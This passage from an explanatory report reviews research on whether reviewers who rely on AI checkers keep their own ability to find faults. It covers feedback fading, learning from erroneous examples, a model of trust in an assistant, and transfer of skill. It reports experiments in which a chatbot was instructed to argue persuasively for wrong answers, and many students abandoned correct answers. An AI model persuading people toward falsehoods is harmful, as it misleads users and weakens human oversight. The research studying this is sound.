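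AI assistants used at work usually don't give help in steps, starting with a hint. A programmer who asks what is wrong with a function will often get the fault, the reason and a corrected version in a single reply. If she wants only a hint first, she has to ask for one, when she would probably rather finish the task.

### Help that stays the same

The strongest evidence against treating fading as essential comes from a meta-analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017). Belland, Walker and colleagues combined 333 outcomes from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. On average, scaffolding improved what students knew and could do by 0.46 standard deviations. Belland's book breaks the result down by what happened to the support over time:

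| Change in support | Number of outcomes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reduced | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Only increased | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| Reduced and increased | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| No change | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |

The differences between these rows are not statistically significant. Belland also found no significant difference between programs that adjusted support to performance, programs that followed a timetable and programs that let students choose.

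With only 12 outcomes in the top row, fading could still be much better than constant support, or slightly worse. The rows also compare different experiments, which varied in much more than fading. Such comparisons can be unstable, as earlier and smaller analyses by the same group show. In *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, which covered 35 studies, support that adapted to performance did significantly better than support that faded on a timetable. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) advised designers to avoid timetabled fading altogether. But in the full analysis, timetabled changes had the highest average of any kind of change, 0.62, from 13 outcomes.

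The bottom row is stronger evidence because it covers nearly two-thirds of the outcomes. Those students learned more than the comparison groups even though their support never changed, which counts against the view that constant help must leave people without skills of their own. But the scaffolds in these experiments helped students who were working out solutions to open-ended problems themselves. That makes them a fair model for an AI tool that asks a reviewer which inputs she has tested, but a poor one for a tool that lists the faults for her.

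### Whether constant feedback breeds dependence

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis, a theory of how feedback could harm people learning a movement. Feedback that tells learners how far off an attempt was brings the next attempt closer to the target, so performance improves during practice. But learners who get it every time may stop attending to their own sense of whether a movement went wrong, and the harm appears only when the feedback stops. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite summarize the hypothesis as predicting that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce error and harms when they rely on it.

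This is in effect a theory of how people fail to learn to check without help, since a learner who is always told the result has little need to detect her own errors. Early experiments seemed to support it. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro (1986) told the US Army that six experiments suggested trainees could rely too much on feedback and fail to learn features of a task, such as marksmanship, that they would need once the feedback stopped. Winstein and Schmidt (1990) reported that people who got feedback on only half of their practice attempts, and less often as practice went on, did better on a later test than people who got it every time.

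Later reviews did not find this pattern reliably. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing feedback had no significant effect during practice, straight afterward or after a delay. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.21 on a delayed one. The estimated benefit is larger on the delayed test, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be chance.

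For some tasks, the opposite of the prediction may even be true. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, found that people learning slalom movements on a ski simulator benefited from frequent feedback. Schorer, Cañal-Bruland and Cobley (2010), in *Frequency of knowledge of results does not influence perceptual learning and retention*, studied perception, which has more in common with inspecting a scan than moving a lever does. The frequency of feedback made no difference for their novices.

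None of this shows that constant feedback is safe. McKay and colleagues judged the studies severely underpowered (far too small to detect effects of a plausible size), so the question remains open for movement as well as for code. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), who had similar results, did not find the predicted reversal as a general rule. But they found that reducing feedback did no harm, and concluded that trainers need not give it after every attempt. If the same holds for reviewing, a company could let people judge some items without the tool's verdict and expect them to learn about as much.

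Feedback also comes after an attempt, but an AI checker often marks the suspect lines before the reviewer has formed a view. The checker is therefore more like the physical guidance in the joystick experiment described earlier, which helped only for a while.

### The calculator as a precedent

Schools have decades of experience with calculators, which teachers do not plan to withdraw. In 1986, Hembree and Dessart combined 79 research reports on calculator use. In almost every grade, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching had better paper-and-pencil skills than students who did not. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. In Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies, students clearly gained when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When students had to take the tests without calculators, the results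 were mixed, but calculator use had not hindered their skills.

So a tool can stay in use permanently without weakening the skill it replaces. The most likely reason is that students with calculators were still taught to do sums by hand, so they practiced both with and without the tool. The fourth-grade result is a single exception, but it fits the idea that a tool does the most harm while people are still learning the skill, as many fourth graders are with long multiplication and division.

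A calculator also takes over less of the work than an AI checker does. The student still chooses the numbers and the operation, and has to notice if the result is absurd. She doesn't need to check the arithmetic, because the calculator hardly ever gets it wrong. An AI checker can take over deciding what looks suspicious, and it can be wrong in ways that only a skilled reader would notice. Most of the calculator tests also required students to produce answers rather than find mistakes in someone else's.

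### Fading help from a language model

In principle, a language model's help is easy to withdraw gradually. A code-review tool could first show a trainee the faulty line with an explanation, then mark only the function that contains it, then report only that the file has a fault, and finally show nothing. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive gradually reduced help, constant help or no help, then test everyone later without the tool.

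Experiments on better AI help do not necessarily show what withdrawing that help gradually does. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* compares coaching messages that a model tailored to each essay with ready-made templates, in a nine-week study of people writing in a second language. Both versions used the same rules for when to step in. The comparison can show whether tailoring matters, but the study does not vary how quickly the help fades or directly observe whether writers take over regulating their own work. The hint-giving tutor tested in Turkish schools limited what its help revealed but did not withdraw that help gradually.

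### Why workplaces don't fade help

At work, AI help normally isn't withdrawn on a schedule, and nobody has the tutor's job of noticing when a person is ready for less. A company can't tell from its records either. If the tool displays the answer, even a reviewer who doesn't know the rule might be right 90 percent of the time. In the knowledge-tracing formula, with P at 0.4, s at 0.1 and g at 0.9, a correct answer then leaves the estimate unchanged, at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4. A manager could look through a year of correct assisted reviews and learn nothing about what the reviewer can do alone.

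A tutor gives a student less help as she improves, but a reviewer also tends to get more help each time the vendor improves the checker, however skilled she already is. Switching the checker off is riskier than withdrawing help in a geometry lesson, because any fault the reviewer misses that day can reach the software's users.

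## Practice with faulty solutions and fallible assistants

If a company never switches its checker off, its reviewers still have one source of practice, which is the checker's mistakes. From these, reviewers may learn to recognize such faults and to examine the checker's verdicts before accepting them. Educational psychologists have tested whether people learn from someone else's errors, mostly with mathematics students. Automation researchers have studied whether people examine an aid's advice more closely after seeing it fail.

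### Studying someone else's mistakes

An erroneous example is a worked example with at least one wrong step. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* describes one from a lesson on decimals, in which the sequence 0.0, 0.4, 0.8 continues with 0.12 and 0.16 instead of 1.2 and 1.6. The mistake is to treat the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, so that 8 plus 4 makes 12.

*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 208 middle school students. One group had to find, explain and correct errors by a fictional student. The other group solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test straight afterward. A week later, the group that had worked on errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, which would put its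 middle student above about 73 percent of the other group.

The students who had worked on errors were also 0.49 standard deviations better at judging whether their own test answers were right. This is a form of unaided checking, though judging one's own work may be easier or harder than judging someone else's. The experiment compared working on errors with solving problems, so it doesn't show whether studying correct solutions would have worked as well.

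One explanation for such benefits is that errors make people stop and think. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of the order and congruency*, describe a theory in which learners progress by getting stuck, reflecting and correcting their understanding. A student explaining why a correct step works can rely on the fact that it is correct, but to explain a wrong step she has to work out which rule it breaks.

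On average, though, the benefit is small. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. Erroneous examples raised learning by 0.136 standard deviations, enough to put the middle student above about 55 percent of the comparison group. Some studies found no benefit. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added erroneous examples to an online fraction tutor, and undergraduates learned no more than they did without them.

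People may also learn more from errors they make themselves. In *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, Wong (2023) found that people who deliberately made and corrected errors were better at applying what they had learned to distant topics than people who spotted and corrected other people's errors. Reviewers mostly work on errors made by other people or AI systems, whereas programmers who write code without AI also fix their own.

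### Who can learn from a faulty solution

Große and Renkl (2007) taught students probability with worked solutions. Some of the material contained only correct solutions, while the rest was half correct and half faulty. According to Wesenberg and colleagues, students with little prior knowledge learned more from correct solutions alone, and students with more prior knowledge learned more from the mixture.

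The expertise reversal effect would predict this result. A beginner may not see why a step is wrong or know what should replace it, while someone who knows the correct method can compare the wrong step with the right one. The result is encouraging for overseers, who usually know their field, although Große and Renkl measured prior knowledge only with a pretest.

Later studies disagree about who benefits. One found that erroneous examples helped only students with less prior knowledge, but its comparison group combined students who had studied correct examples with students who had only solved problems. Another found the same pattern as Große and Renkl when it compared the top and bottom quarters of its students, but not when it analyzed all of them together. Several found that prior knowledge made no difference. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners*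 (2026) reports that, among students with low prior knowledge, those who studied buggy examples did about as well afterward as a control group, while guided examples cut the time per test problem from 12.3 minutes to 8.6.

How well novices find errors also depends on the kind of error. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students code with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, breaks the grammar of the programming language. Code with a semantic error runs but does the wrong thing, like the leave program described earlier that missed a clash on March 5. Novices found the syntactic errors but rarely the semantic ones. Programming software catches most syntactic errors automatically, so human reviewers are needed mainly to find semantic errors.

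Combining faulty and correct solutions has worked better in studies than the average result for erroneous examples suggests. Wesenberg and colleagues list seven studies that compared a mixture with correct solutions alone. The mixture had better results in six of them, especially when students had to compare the faulty and correct solutions. In their own experiment with 83 university students, the order of the correct and faulty examples made no difference to test performance, but students who saw the faulty one first judged their own performance more accurately.

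### Explaining what went wrong

Students learn more from faulty solutions when someone explains the fault. In the 2025 meta-analysis, erroneous examples helped more if students got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Stark, Kopp and Fischer found much the same when they randomly assigned 153 medical students to study cases with or without errors, followed by either the correct result alone or more detailed feedback. Students gained diagnostic knowledge mainly from the cases with errors and detailed feedback, whatever their prior knowledge. According to UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university guide for teachers, a 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer also concluded that the benefit depends on prompts and feedback, as well as on task difficulty and the learner's knowledge.

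People can also learn to explain errors better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from errors?*, had 91 medical students study faulty statistics solutions once a week for ten weeks. The instructors first showed 47 of the students how to think aloud about an error, and worked through correct examples for the other 44. The first group averaged 78.0 on the midterm exam and the second 74.3. The course then stopped using faulty solutions, and the gap was slightly wider on the final exam, at 77.5 to 72.5. Because both groups studied errors, the experiment shows the value of learning to explain them, but not whether studying errors helps in itself.

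*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) suggests applying this to AI output by having students state what an AI system's solution claims, identify the first invalid step, explain why that step fails and propose a correction. A reviewer could do the same whenever she discovers that her checker was wrong.

But this would teach her to analyze a fault she already knows about, and her job also includes noticing faults. The students in Wang's course knew that every solution in their exercises was wrong, so they never had to decide whether to be suspicious. Most of the work a reviewer sees is sound. If she practiced only on faulty items, she might become more willing to flag work without getting better at telling faulty work from sound work. Training material for reviewers should therefore mix the two and leave each item unlabeled until the reviewer has judged it.

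### Seeing an aid fail

In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's (2008) study of automated decision aids, operators who had seen the aid fail checked its advice more than operators who had only been warned that it could fail, as Trattner reports.

So the training countered deference to the aid, which is one cause of missed errors. It could not guarantee that operators who checked the aid's advice would recognize when it was wrong, because that also takes knowledge of the process. Operators checked more while the aid was running, but this does not show that they became better at finding faults without it.

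People can also overreact to an assistant's mistakes. In a 2015 study that Trattner cites, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it, even when they would do better to keep using it. A reviewer who ignores her checker has to look for faults herself, which may be good practice, but any faults she misses that the checker would have caught will reach the users.

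### How checking could turn into learning

If people check more after they have seen an aid fail, and learn from checking, training with an assistant that makes mistakes could teach them more than training with one that doesn't. Trattner develops this idea mathematically in Verification Learning Theory. The theory applies to training in which people judge claims while seeing an assistant's verdict, then read a correct explanation from another source.

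One of Trattner's examples is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. The only evidence is a trial in trained athletes, so the right verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. If the learner only has to give a verdict, she can copy the assistant's. Trattner calls this a copyable task. A check-requiring task, like the question about the booking rules described earlier, gives her nothing to copy. It might ask her which change to the trial would alter the verdict:

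- running it in adults who don't exercise regularly
- running it for ten weeks instead of eight
- testing performance on a bicycle instead of a treadmill

She won't see that only the change of participants matters unless she asks whether the people in the trial are the ones the claim is about.

An attempt to apply that rule to the evidence is a check, even if she gets it wrong. A correct answer that she copied is not. When the task is copyable, she can choose whether to check, and the theory assumes that her choice depends on how reliable she thinks the assistant is:

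perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability she was told the assistant has, n is the number of its verdicts she has seen, and m is the number of those that were right. The weight κ is the number of verdicts that would count as much to her as the original statement.

Suppose she hears that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, and κ is 10. If its next twenty verdicts are all correct, her estimate rises to (8 + 20) / 30, or 0.93. If sixteen of the twenty are correct, it stays at (8 + 16) / 30, or 0.80. A warning therefore wears off unless the assistant keeps making errors. With a very good assistant, the warning has little lasting effect. After 200 verdicts, 196 of them correct, her estimate would be 0.97.

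The chance that she checks a given claim is:

q = T + (1 − T)h

T is 1 if the task requires a check and 0 if she can copy the answer. The chance that she checks by choice, h, falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and rises with her confidence in her own judgment. If the task requires a check, q is 1 whatever she thinks of the assistant.

Each check then strengthens her memory of the rule:

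strength = ln(e^β + Σ w t^−d)

The sum has one term for each time she practiced the rule. In each term, t is the time since that practice, d sets how fast the memory fades, and the weight w is 1 if she made the check and much smaller if she only read the explanation. β is the strength of the rule before training. For example, if d is 0.5 and t is in days, one check adds 0.38 to the sum after a week and 0.11 after 90 days. If reading without a check has a weight of 0.1, she would have to read ten explanations to gain as much as she would from one check. In the full model, d is larger when the rule is already strong at the time of practice, so the memory from spaced checks lasts longer than the memory from crammed ones. The stronger the rule is, the more likely she is to recognize a new claim that calls for it.

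### Why a flawless assistant might teach less

The theory predicts that people who train with an assistant that is always right can become worse at judging claims alone than people who train with one that sometimes errs. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. It should occur only when people can complete the task by copying the assistant's answers, since a task that requires checking makes everyone check, whichever assistant they have.

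Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of plausible parameter values. The simulated learners practiced on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test without the assistant 90 days later. The table shows the share of practice claims they checked and how much better they did on the test than learners who had copyable tasks and an assistant that was always right. The gains are medians across the parameter sets, in percentage points of accuracy.

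| Practice | Claims checked | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, assistant always right | 16% | – |
| Copyable task, assistant said to err but always right | 40% | 2.4 |
| Copyable task, assistant errs as often as stated | 57% | 3.6 |
| Check-requiring task, any of these assistants | 100% | 5.8 |

When the assistant was always right, simulated learners who were more accurate during practice tended to be less accurate 90 days later, because they had copied its answers.

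Nobody has yet tested the theory on real people. Trattner's equations assume that learners gain from checking, so the simulated learners did. The size of the gain varied widely with the parameters. If people learn nearly as much by reading an explanation as by checking first, as novices may, a fallible assistant has almost no advantage.

Trattner considers the riskiest assumption to be that every check teaches the same amount, whatever prompted it. Someone who distrusts the assistant might study the evidence more carefully, or remember a correction better because it surprised her. If so, doubt would still help people who have to check anyway. Trattner estimates that an experiment would need about 530 people in each group to rule out an effect larger than two percentage points.

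The theory also doesn't cover the decline of skills that experienced overseers already have, or everyday work in which nobody explains afterward which verdicts were right. It does suggest that a company need not make its checker worse to help reviewers learn. Asking a reviewer what change would make the code fail should teach her at least as much as a less reliable checker would.

### When the assistant is always wrong

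The theory depends on people noticing that an assistant is unreliable and trusting it less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

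The 123 students in Experiment 1 got feedback after each conversation telling them the correct answer, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 got none. Both experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many of the students who had conversations switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question.

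| Last question | Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback became less willing to follow a chatbot that had been wrong. Among students who received none, the chatbot's record had no significant effect on whether they followed it, and almost half gave up a confident, correct answer after talking to a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

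Both results are compatible with Trattner's equation for perceived reliability. A student who never learns the correct answers has no new verdicts to count, so m and n stay at zero and her estimate doesn't change. Even with feedback, her estimate may stay fairly high after four errors. If she starts at 0.9, four wrong verdicts in a row lower it only to 0.64 when κ is 10, but to 0.30 when κ is 2.

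Jones and colleagues also found that people tend to trust a chatbot at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. In a fourth experiment, with feedback, they compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisors who had the same instructions to persuade. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83 percent of the time and with the human advisors 65 percent. In the last conversation, 90 percent switched to GPT-5's answer if it had been right throughout, compared with 55 percent if it had been right half the time.

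The link between doubting an assistant and acting on that doubt looks weaker. In Experiment 2, students who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated their chatbot incorrect more often than students who had talked to the always-right one, but they followed it just as readily. Students in Experiment 3 could partly tell true arguments from false ones without feedback. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But resisting some of its false arguments didn't make them warier of it on the last question.

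These experiments don't show that people who trust an assistant less check more. Each question had only two possible answers, so a student who had learned that the chatbot was always wrong could pick the other one without thinking about the question. Students who saw only hints, with no reasoning to examine, also responded to the chatbot's record. When they got feedback, 25 percent switched after four correct hints and 6 percent after four wrong ones. The researchers also did not test whether anyone became better at answering such questions alone, the outcome Trattner's theory is meant to predict.

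At work, feedback is often late or missing. A fault that the checker misses may stay hidden for months, unless the company planted it and can tell the reviewer at once. She may count the checker's verdict as correct because nobody has complained. In the earlier example, if she never hears about the four wrong verdicts out of twenty, her estimate of the checker rises to 0.93 when it should have stayed at 0.80. She would then check less because of errors they had both missed.

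## Whether learning to solve problems carries over to finding errors

In most of the experiments described so far, people learned to solve problems and were then tested on solving them, whereas an overseer has to judge an existing solution. Some knowledge helps with both tasks, but what people gain from practice depends partly on how they used their knowledge while practicing, so someone who can write good code may not be able to spot bad code.

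### A test rewards the thinking people practiced

In 1977, the psychologists Morris, Bransford and Franks asked people about the meaning of some words, such as whether "train" fits the sentence "The ___ had a silver engine", and the sound of others, such as whether "eagle" rhymes with "legal". On an ordinary memory test, people recognized 84 percent of the words they had matched by meaning and 63 percent of those they had matched by sound. Other people took a test that asked which new words rhymed with the ones they had studied. They scored 49 percent on words they had matched by sound and 33 percent on words they had matched by meaning.

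Practice helps on a later test to the extent that the test calls for the same kind of thinking. This principle is called transfer-appropriate processing.

Whether people gain more from producing something or from reading it can also depend on the test. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of the psychologist's early research, describes an experiment in which people read a word on its own, read it in context, or worked it out from a clue without seeing it. They then took a test that required them to identify words by sight. They identified 82 percent of the words they had read without context, 75 percent of those they had read in context and 67 percent of those they had worked out, compared with 60 percent of new words. When they instead had to remember which words had come up earlier, the order reversed, and they did best on the words they had worked out.

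Remembering single words is very different from reviewing software, but skills show a similar pattern. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) studied how people learn rules from examples. In such experiments, an example might be a sport played on Friday at three and again on Sunday at two, so the rule is to add two days and subtract an hour. People who practice working out the second day and time from the first become faster at that than at working out the first from the second. With practice, they rely less on the original example, but their knowledge becomes more tied to one way of using the rule.

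Anderson and colleagues cite studies of programming that found the same asymmetry. Learners of the language Lisp practiced either predicting what code produces or writing code that produces a given result, and practice at one did not help equally with the other. A code reviewer has to predict what code will do and, when a result is wrong, work back to the line responsible. Writing code gives her some practice at both, especially when she fixes her own mistakes, but it is mostly practice at turning a goal into a program.

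### Knowing something and noticing that it applies

People who have the right knowledge may not think to use it. In 1980, Gick and Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumor with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. About one person in ten thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along several roads. About three in ten solved the puzzle, though the story contained the solution. When the researchers suggested that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it.

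*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps. A student has to recognize that something she knows is relevant, recall it accurately and then apply it. Nearly half of Gick and Holyoak's readers seem to have failed only at the first step, since they solved the puzzle once they had the hint.

An AI checker that reports a possible problem with time zones gives a reviewer a similar hint. She may handle a hundred such warnings well and conclude that she knows how to find time-zone faults. Without the checker, she has to think to check time zones herself, which she has had little practice doing.

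The gains from practice can also be limited to the material practiced. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who trained himself to remember very long strings of digits, partly by treating them as running times. When researchers tested him on letters, he could remember only about seven. He had learned a way of coding digits, but his general memory had not improved.

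General rules can carry over more widely. In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample is a better guide than a small one, using examples from sports for some students and from ability testing for others. When tested immediately, the students applied the rule about equally well to both subjects. Two weeks later, they did better on the subject they had studied, but on the other subject they still outperformed students who had received no training.

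Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but noted that most of the trained students still did not apply the rule. Longer training may do more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning and their ability to notice confounded variables, including in everyday problems. People in both fields spend years asking whether evidence supports a conclusion, which is similar to checking work for errors.

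### How far practice is from the test

Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that psychologists have disagreed about transfer for a century partly because they were comparing different things. They propose nine dimensions on which a later task can differ from practice, three about what a person carries over and six about the circumstances.

Suppose a reviewer practices for several months with a checker that marks suspect lines. A year later, she has to review code alone, and it contains a kind of fault she has never seen. The table shows where she falls on each dimension.

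| Dimension | What can vary | The reviewer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A principle, since no bug she remembers matches this one |
| Performance change | Working faster, more accurately or in a different way | A different way, since she has to search the whole change herself |
| Memory demands | Using a skill on request, or first having to think of it | She has to think of the right check herself |
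| Knowledge domain | The subject | Near: software both times |
| Physical context | The place | Near: the same office |
| Temporal context | The time between practice and test | Far: a year |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as study or work | Near: work both times |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Far, if the checker counts as company |
| Modality | The form of the task, such as written or spoken | Near: reading code both times |

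A manager's practice is hard to carry over when a year has passed, the checker is gone and she has to think of the right check without a prompt. She might assume it will carry over anyway because she does the same job in the same office.

Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for one average effect of far transfer. They find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but other important conditions remain untested.

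Trattner suggests a simpler scale for tests of unaided checking. Near-transfer items resemble the practice items in subject and evidence structure. Intermediate items keep the subject but need a different kind of evidence, and far items need the same strategy in a different subject. Each level should include both true and false claims, because a false claim is not necessarily far from what people practiced.

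### Teaching people to find faults

In the 1980s, many teachers hoped that children who learned the programming language Logo would become better thinkers in general. Daily Papert's *Debate Grows on LOGO’s Effect on Thinking Skills* reports that in studies at the Bank Street College of Education in New York, children who learned to program did not develop exceptional problem-solving skills that they could use elsewhere. Roy Pea, who conducted the studies, recommended teaching children explicitly how to apply the principles of programming.

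Klahr and Carver did this with debugging in a 1988 study of children aged about 8 to 11. In pilot studies of two Logo courses, children had not learned to debug effectively by discovery. The researchers then worked out what a person has to do to find a bug, and taught it as a procedure:

1. Run the program and compare the result with the plan.
2. Describe the difference and list the kinds of bug that could cause it.
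3. Use the program's structure to decide where such a bug is likely to be.
4. Check that place, correct the bug and run the program again.

If a program draws a house with its roof upside down, a child following this procedure would suspect a wrong turn and go straight to the part that draws the roof.

The children became better at debugging Logo programs, and also at a task without computers. In that task, they got written directions, such as instructions for arranging objects, along with the intended and actual results, and had to find the faulty instruction. So the skill carried over from code to ordinary language. But *The Effect of Experience on Across-Domain Transfer of Diagnostic Skill* (Lee and Pennington, 1993) reports Singley and Anderson's objection that the training and transfer problems looked alike on the surface. The children also knew that each set of directions contained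 a fault.

Other work also indicates that finding faults needs to be taught separately. Wescourt and Hemphill (1978), in *Representing and Teaching Knowledge for Troubleshooting/Debugging*, described novices who tested their programs poorly, ignored clues in a bug's visible effects and made hasty repairs. Ahn, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Debugging Skills*, had two groups of young children practice detecting and fixing errors, one with more physical acting-out than the other, before they debugged programs on an iPad. Both groups did better than a control group. The practice closely matched the test, so the result is good evidence only for near transfer.

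### Skill at deciding where to look

Lee and Pennington tested whether long experience in one field could help people find faults in another. They recruited eight graduate students with an average of 9.9 years of programming experience, and eight graduate students of English literature with none. Neither group knew electronics, and the two groups had similar scores on a standard graduate admissions test. Everyone had to find the faulty line in five programs and the faulty part in five electronic circuits. The researchers explained how each kind of line and part should work, and participants could press a button to see the expected and actual results.

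They used four levels to score how people searched. To see how the levels differ, suppose a program calculates an invoice. The items cost $100 before a 10 percent discount, and delivery is $8, so the total should be $98. The program displays the correct item subtotal of $100 but a final total of $97.20.

| Level | Way of searching | On the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test parts at random | Pick any line |
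| 1 | Follow a fixed order | Read from the first line down |
| 2 | Narrow the search to one area | Skip the lines before the subtotal, which is right |
| 3 | Reason from the kind of error to its cause | See that the missing 80 cents is 10 percent of the delivery charge, and check where the discount applies |

At level 3, the reviewer finds almost at once that the program has added delivery before taking off the discount.

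The programmers averaged 2.8 on both programs and circuits, and the literature students averaged 1.5 on both. The literature students could solve the problems, but their sessions took two and a half to three hours, compared with an hour to an hour and a half for the programmers. When the two scorers disagreed about someone's level, the researchers used the lower score for programmers and the higher one for literature students. This scoring rule worked against the result they expected.

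This is encouraging for experienced reviewers, because the programmers applied a skill from one field to another without prompting. But the study had only 16 participants, and the programmers may have chosen their field because they already liked tracing faults. They had also spent years both writing and debugging programs, so the study cannot show whether writing alone would have taught them to search this way. And like the medical students who studied faulty statistics solutions, they knew in advance that something was wrong.

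### When one rule serves both tasks

Practice at producing something is most likely to help people judge it when the same rule applies to both tasks. Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, taught children to change only one thing at a time in an experiment. A child testing whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll farther, for example, should use the same ball and surface each time. She can use this rule to design her own experiment or to find the flaw in someone else's.

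The 87 children, aged 7 to 10, designed experiments and judged them. Explicit teaching, combined with questions about their reasons, helped them learn the rule and use it in new experiments. Seven months later, fourth-graders who had taken part were better than their classmates at judging whether experiments on other subjects were fair, but third-graders who had taken part were not. Because the lessons included practice at judging experiments, these results don't show that practice at designing them would have been enough.

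Many faults in code break rules that programmers also need when writing code, such as closing a file after using it. A reviewer who still writes some code by hand probably gets useful practice at checking for these faults. But writing code gives her much less practice at searching hundreds of lines of someone else's code without knowing which rule it might break.

### What a reviewer would have to practice

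Training for unaided checking should therefore include the work a checking tool usually does for the reviewer, starting with deciding where to look. If the tool always highlights the suspect lines, she can become very good at judging them without ever practicing how to choose which lines to examine. An instructor could give her the faulty invoice program with no lines marked and ask which part she would examine first and why.

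She also has to practice working out what to expect before she reads the answer. The people in Lee and Pennington's study could press a button to see the correct result, and Klahr and Carver's children got the intended result with each set of directions. But a reviewer of AI-written code may not be given the correct total, and $97.20 looks reasonable. If she first calculates $98 from the description, she will notice the difference.

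A company could require reviewers to enter such a prediction before the tool displays its verdict, but Trattner warns that a required first judgment doesn't prove that a person examined the evidence. A hurried reviewer could type "looks fine" every time, though asking for a specific number makes that harder.

Recognizing which test applies is probably the hardest part to teach, as Gick and Holyoak's puzzle suggests. In a 1983 study, they found that people were more likely to think of the solution unprompted if they had compared two stories with the same underlying idea. A reviewer could likewise compare the invoice program with a payroll program that bases pension contributions on a worker's travel expenses as well as her salary. Both programs apply a percentage to the wrong amount, so the useful test is to ask which amount each percentage is calculated on.

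Some weeks later, an instructor could check what a student learned by giving her a mix of correct and faulty programs, including one that calculates a restaurant bill and charges tax on the tip when the rules exempt it. If she finds that error only after someone suggests looking at the percentages, she has learned how to do that check but not when to use it.

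## How people solve problems after AI help is taken away

Finding the fault in a solution takes more than the ability to solve the problem, but a reviewer who can't solve it herself has little to compare the solution with. Researchers have tested how AI help affects problem solving much more often than how it affects checking. In a typical experiment, they let some people practice with an AI tool, remove it, and give everyone the same test. The people who practiced with AI scored lower than the others in some experiments and higher in others. What the tool did during practice seems to explain part of the difference between experiments, though the tasks and the timing of the tests also varied.

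### Help that supplies answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each study session, students first solved practice problems on math their class had already covered. One group had only the textbook and their notes. Another group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

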